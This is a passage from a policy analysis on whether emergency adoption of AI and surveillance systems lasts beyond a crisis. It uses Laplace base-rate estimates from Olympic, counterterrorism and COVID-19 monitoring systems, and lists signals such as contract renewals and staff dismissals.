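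The model's danger therefore limited general access to it for about two months, but also gave defenders a reason to adopt it early. Their demand could easily last, because they have reason to check the same software again each time attackers obtain a more capable model. But many of these organisations would have bought a similar model that summer anyway, so the project may have brought their use forward by only a few months.

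On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*). The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, but both brought forward their own switch to newer standards to the first half of 2027. They were going to switch anyway, so the first effect of the discovery was to speed up the adoption of newer cryptography rather than AI. It would also increase AI adoption if organisations used AI to find and replace old code that they would otherwise have updated by hand, but it is too early to know whether they will.

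### A base rate for emergency systems

A forecaster can start from how often emergency systems have lasted in the past. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 8 of 12 did. Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which keeps a short record from producing a forecast of 0% or 100%:

(8 + 1) / (12 + 2) = 9/14 ≈ 64%.

If survivors are twice as likely as closed systems to appear in the record, the 9-to-5 odds of survival should be halved to 4.5 to 5, a probability of about 47% (4.5/9.5).

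Real cases give a lower figure. The next table covers monitoring and data systems that began operating for an exceptional event before 2026 and whose later history is reasonably clear. "Kept" means the system was still in use or authorised in the latest accounts, some of which are years old.

| Event | Kept | Ended | Laplace estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Games and World Cups | Beijing's 2008 cameras, Athens's cameras, Vancouver's own cameras, JR East's facial recognition, France's video trial | Vancouver's rented cameras, Germany's 2006 mobile cameras, Tokyo's accreditation checks, Beijing's 2022 health app | 6/11, or 55% |
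| Terrorist attacks | City of London cordon, US airport screening, US border fingerprints, French intelligence algorithms | US bulk phone records, US registration of men from 25 countries | 5/8, or 63% |
| COVID-19 | Aarogya Setu, England's health data platform | TraceTogether, Corona-Warn-App, Luca, NHS COVID-19 app, SwissCovid, COVIDSafe, Colorado's alerts, Israel's patient tracking, South Korea's tracing platform, China's health codes | 3/14, or 21% |
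| All | 11 | 16 | 12/29, or 41% |

If systems that survived are twice as likely to be recorded as those that closed, the overall survival estimate falls from 41% to 26%. That correction is probably too strong, because tracing apps were easy to list and most of them closed. The ten COVID-19 systems also ended for much the same reason, so they are not independent evidence. Giving each kind of event equal weight raises the estimate to 46%.

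Several classifications are debatable. France's video trial is still temporary, and Aarogya Setu no longer traces contacts. Counting both as ended lowers the estimate to 34%. The table leaves out EU data retention and Section 702, which fit neither column.

These percentages measure the chance that systems introduced during an event survive it. The chance of a ratchet effect, in which the event permanently raises use above its old trend, must be lower, because some surviving systems, such as Beijing's cameras, might have arrived anyway.

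For advanced AI, the differences between the rows are more useful than the total. An AI tool that only predicts the spread of one virus resembles the tracing apps, so about 20% is a sensible starting estimate of the chance that it stays in use. A general assistant that a ministry introduces during the same pandemic is more like street cameras, which had ordinary uses afterwards, so its chance should be above one half. But the ministry might well have adopted the assistant without the pandemic, in which case its survival would be weak evidence about the crisis's effect.

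### Signs a forecaster could watch

AI use is rising even without a crisis, so the number of users is weak evidence that an emergency use will last. Decisions that are hard to reverse are better evidence.

| What to watch | Use is likely to last if the organisation | Use is likely to end if the organisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Renewal date | Pays the full price once free or emergency terms end | Lets the contract or legal power expire |
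| Staff | Dismisses the people who did the work before | Keeps them and practises the old method |
| Data | Keeps the data and finds new uses for it | Deletes the data and lets outsiders check |
| Human review | Keeps the shorter emergency checks | Restores the normal time for each decision |
| Evaluation | Widens the system before the results arrive | Sets a threshold for failure and applies it |

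None of these signs is decisive on its own, as the revival of France's video trial and Seattle's stadium cameras showed. A forecaster should therefore check them again after the next budget or election.

Deletion is also less conclusive for AI models than for contact records. Barnett notes that the files of the largest open models are only about a terabyte and that developers routinely make many copies during training, so no country can yet prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy. A government can stop using a model and still be able to restore it within days. Dismissed staff and lost skills are harder to restore, so they are a better sign of whether adoption is permanent.

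The forecaster also needs a benchmark from before the crisis. Lichtenberg reports that 28.2% of American businesses expect to be using AI within six months. If a major crisis began now and use reached 28% by June 2027, the crisis would not have accelerated adoption by that measure, even if many new users gave it as their reason.
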